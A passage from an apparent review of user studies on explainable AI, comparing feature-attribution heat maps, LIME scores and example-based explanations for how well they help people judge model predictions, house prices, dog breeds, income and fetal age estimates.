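| None | 722 | 89 | 49 | 3.66 |
| Feature scores | 620 | 173 | 67 | 3.92 |
| Similar houses | 759 | 88 | 13 | 4.07 |
| Both | 736 | 101 | 23 | 4.13 |

Participants felt that feature scores made the model more transparent than no explanation did, but they predicted its output significantly less well with the scores. Some of their comments suggest this is because a bar can show that living area matters without showing how much it would change the prediction.

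Similar houses did better than feature scores on both measures. But in the prediction test they were not significantly better than no explanation, and the number of wrong answers was almost the same (88 against 89). The examples mainly made people more willing to answer.

This study is also one of the few to compare a hybrid explanation directly with its parts. Showing feature scores and similar houses together was no better than showing the similar houses alone, either in the ratings or in the test. Some participants said they looked at one chart and ignored the other, and others found the amount of information overwhelming.

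The test had two weaknesses. First, it was easy. Adhikari had removed all the medium-priced houses, and people were right 84% of the time without any explanation. Second, each type of explanation was shown with a different set of ten houses, and each set was the same for every participant. The houses shown with feature scores may have been harder to judge, so the study can't establish that the scores themselves confused people.

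### Can people tell when the model is wrong?

Explanations can make people more willing to accept whatever a model predicts. This can look like better judgement if the model is usually right. Suppose a loan officer accepts or reverses a model's yes-or-no predictions without any ability to tell the right ones from the wrong ones. Her accuracy then depends only on how often she accepts and how often the model is right:

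| Share of predictions she accepts | Model right 80% of the time | Model right a third of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 40% |
| 90% | 74% | 37% |

If an explanation raises the share of predictions she accepts from 80% to 90%, her accuracy rises by 6 points with the good model and falls by 3 with the bad one, even though she has become no better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. Researchers therefore have to report separately how people respond to correct and incorrect predictions, or at least how many of each they saw.

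*HIVE* showed nearly 1,000 participants explanations from Grad-CAM, the prototype networks ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches of an image. *HIVE* reports that the explanations made people trust the predictions, including incorrect ones, but did not differ enough between correct and incorrect predictions for people to tell them apart.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that *HIVE* tested prototype methods unfairly. *HIVE* hid the similarity scores from participants and showed them the prototypes one class at a time, although many of these networks compare an image with the prototypes of all classes. It also asked for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which people differ greatly. The 2023 paper proposes a rival test, but its criticism is reasonable. Someone who can't see the scores can't notice,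 for example, that two bird species were almost tied.

Röber and colleagues cite work by Kaur and colleagues (2020) showing that even data scientists tend to rely too much on AI systems that come with explanations. They also cite two experiments, by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) and Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in which explanations did not help people identify incorrect predictions.

#### Heat maps against similar images

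*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared how well feature scores and examples help people spot a network's errors. Participants saw a photograph, the network's label for it and the network's confidence in that label, and had to say whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heat map of feature scores, and others saw the three training images of the predicted class that the network represented most similarly to the photograph.

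The main study had 320 participants without special training. Half of them judged everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and the other half judged breeds of dog. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial, meaning that the researchers had altered them slightly to fool the network. Average accuracy was:

| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dogs |
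|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation, a removal-based heat map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map made without the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, similar images were significantly better than Grad-CAM. The heat maps in the fourth row are a useful control because they came from separate software that finds the main object in a picture, so they contained no information about the network being explained. The differences between the three kinds of heat map were not significant, so Grad-CAM apparently helped people no more than pointing out the main object did.

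Similar images look much less helpful in the dog results, where participants who saw them did significantly worse than those who saw confidence alone. All the groups did badly, though. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so a participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%.

The adversarial photographs caused much of this failure. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on unaltered photographs, weighted by how often the network is right or wrong in practice. For dogs, people who saw similar images reached 82.9%, while a rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 50% reached 81.1%. The other groups did worse than the rule. On adversarial photographs, the similar images often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and people without expert knowledge accepted the wrong label.

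Similar images helped most when people knew what to look for. In one example, the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The three training images of lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the photographed bird lacked, so a participant could see the label was wrong. A heat map would often highlight the bird whether the label was right or wrong.

Eleven machine learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. The six who saw similar images averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heat maps averaged 68.0%. The groups are too small to be conclusive, but the result suggests that participants' inexperience wasn't the only reason for the heat maps' poor results.

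Automatic tests would not have predicted these results. Three common ones measure how well a heat map covers the object a person has outlined in the photograph. The correlation between their scores and participants' accuracy was never higher than 0.22 and was close to zero in most comparisons.

### Do people make better decisions?

A decision-maker can also use her own knowledge, so the relevant comparison is between her decisions with the explanation, her decisions without it and the model's decisions alone. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and a model together do better than either would alone.

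*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) found this for examples but not for feature scores. The 26 participants either judged from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000, or guessed a person's profession from a short biography. They first decided 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases with the model's prediction, half of them with LIME scores and half with the two most similar people in the training data. The model was wrong in 6 of the 16 cases.

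With LIME scores, participants did no better than they had done alone, and they accepted too many of the model's mistakes. With examples, they accepted fewer mistakes and achieved complementary performance, meaning that they and the model did better together than either did alone. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments showed that the coloured words in the biographies drew attention away from the text. One participant described the approach as "scan the pink, scan the blue". The examples were separate from the case, so people could form their own opinion first.

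However, the two explanations also gave participants different information. The examples included both the model's prediction for each similar person and the correct answer, so participants could see when the model had been wrong about someone similar and might be wrong again. LIME scores contained no such information. The researchers point out that copying the correct answer of the nearest example would give only 60% to 63% accuracy on these tasks. But that is close to the model's 62.5% on the 16 cases, so the examples gave participants a second source of evidence about as accurate as the model's prediction.

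The software also chose the examples by comparing the people's details or the words in their biographies, without using the model. The examples could therefore help participants with the task while revealing little about how the model worked. Most participants had experience with machine learning, so the results may not apply to ordinary loan officers.

In contrast, an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, which Chen, Liao and colleagues discuss, found that examples were worse than feature scores at helping people rely on a model only when they should. The studies used different tasks and different kinds of examples, so it isn't clear which difference led to the opposite results.

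#### Prototypes in ultrasound

Medical studies make it possible to test explanations on people who do related work every day. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image. Their model is a prototype network similar to ProtoPNet. The clinicians judged 65 images in each of three stages:

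| Stage | Average error | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 23.5 days | 3.18 |
| With the model's prediction | 15.7 days | 3.33 |
| With the prediction and its explanation | 14.3 days | 3.39 |

The model's prediction greatly reduced the clinicians' errors. Adding the explanation reduced them slightly further, but not significantly, although the clinicians' confidence rose significantly. Their reported trust in the model and reliance on it did not change significantly. *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson's thesis (2024), says that explanations can reduce trust, but the apparent fall in the published paper could be due to chance.

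The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by always copying its estimates. The clinicians had no training in estimating age by eye, so the result may poorly reflect how they would use such a model in their usual work.

Ten people are also too few to rule out a useful benefit. The published averages and spreads are consistent with anything from the explanations increasing error by about 4 days to reducing it by about 7. All the clinicians went through the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

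Individual results varied widely around the averages. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% of images with explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Neither age nor clinical experience predicted who would benefit, but clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to be those whose errors had fallen (correlation 0.74).

This contrasts with the text detector experiment, where people gave the highest rating to the method that served them worst, and with a study by Nagendran and colleagues, cited by Nicolson and colleagues, which found no correlation between how useful doctors found explanations and how much they influenced the doctors' prescriptions. Self-reports may be more accurate when people describe their experience of a task they have just finished than when they predict how much an explanation will help. This is only a guess from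 three studies that differ in many other ways.

Other medical research is more encouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, identifies 11 studies out of 57 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI system's competence. In one, the researchers varied whether the system's recommendations were correct, and clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But three of the 11 also found signs of overreliance or similar biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. Many of the systems also showed how certain they were or gave feedback on their performance, which makes it hard to attribute the good results to the explanations alone.

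### Are examples better than feature scores in general?

The best evidence that examples help people judge a model's output comes from photographs of familiar things. A person can compare two birds at a glance and knows roughly what makes them different. With dog breeds, people lacked that knowledge, and the advantage of examples disappeared when the researchers added adversarial images.

Tabular examples are harder to compare. Several participants in Adhikari's study complained that the rows of numbers looked cluttered and that they couldn't tell which features mattered. A loan officer comparing two past borrowers on 20 features would have the same difficulty. Examples still did better than feature scores in that study and in the one by Chen, Liao and colleagues, but Wang and Yin found the opposite. There isn't yet good evidence that examples work better than feature scores for tables or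 text.

Even where examples did better, the explanations being compared usually gave participants different information. In the house price study, participants saw similar houses labelled as high or low in value and then had to classify another house close by. They could often find the answer by looking for the nearest match, so the test suited examples particularly well. In the income study, the examples included correct answers, which the feature scores did not.

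A fairer experiment would show both groups the same similar cases with the same outcomes, and add feature scores for only one group. A third group could see randomly chosen cases, to test whether the selection method matters. Nguyen and colleagues came closest to this, because everyone in their study saw three random training images of the predicted class before each question. The advantage of the similar images on ImageNet therefore came from more than seeing examples of the predicted class.

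All the examples in these experiments were similar cases or prototypes. Chen, Liao and colleagues mention influence functions as a more sophisticated way to choose examples, but used nearest neighbours for simplicity. The results are therefore relevant to retrieval and hybrid methods, but do not establish whether showing people the most influential training examples would help them judge a model's output.
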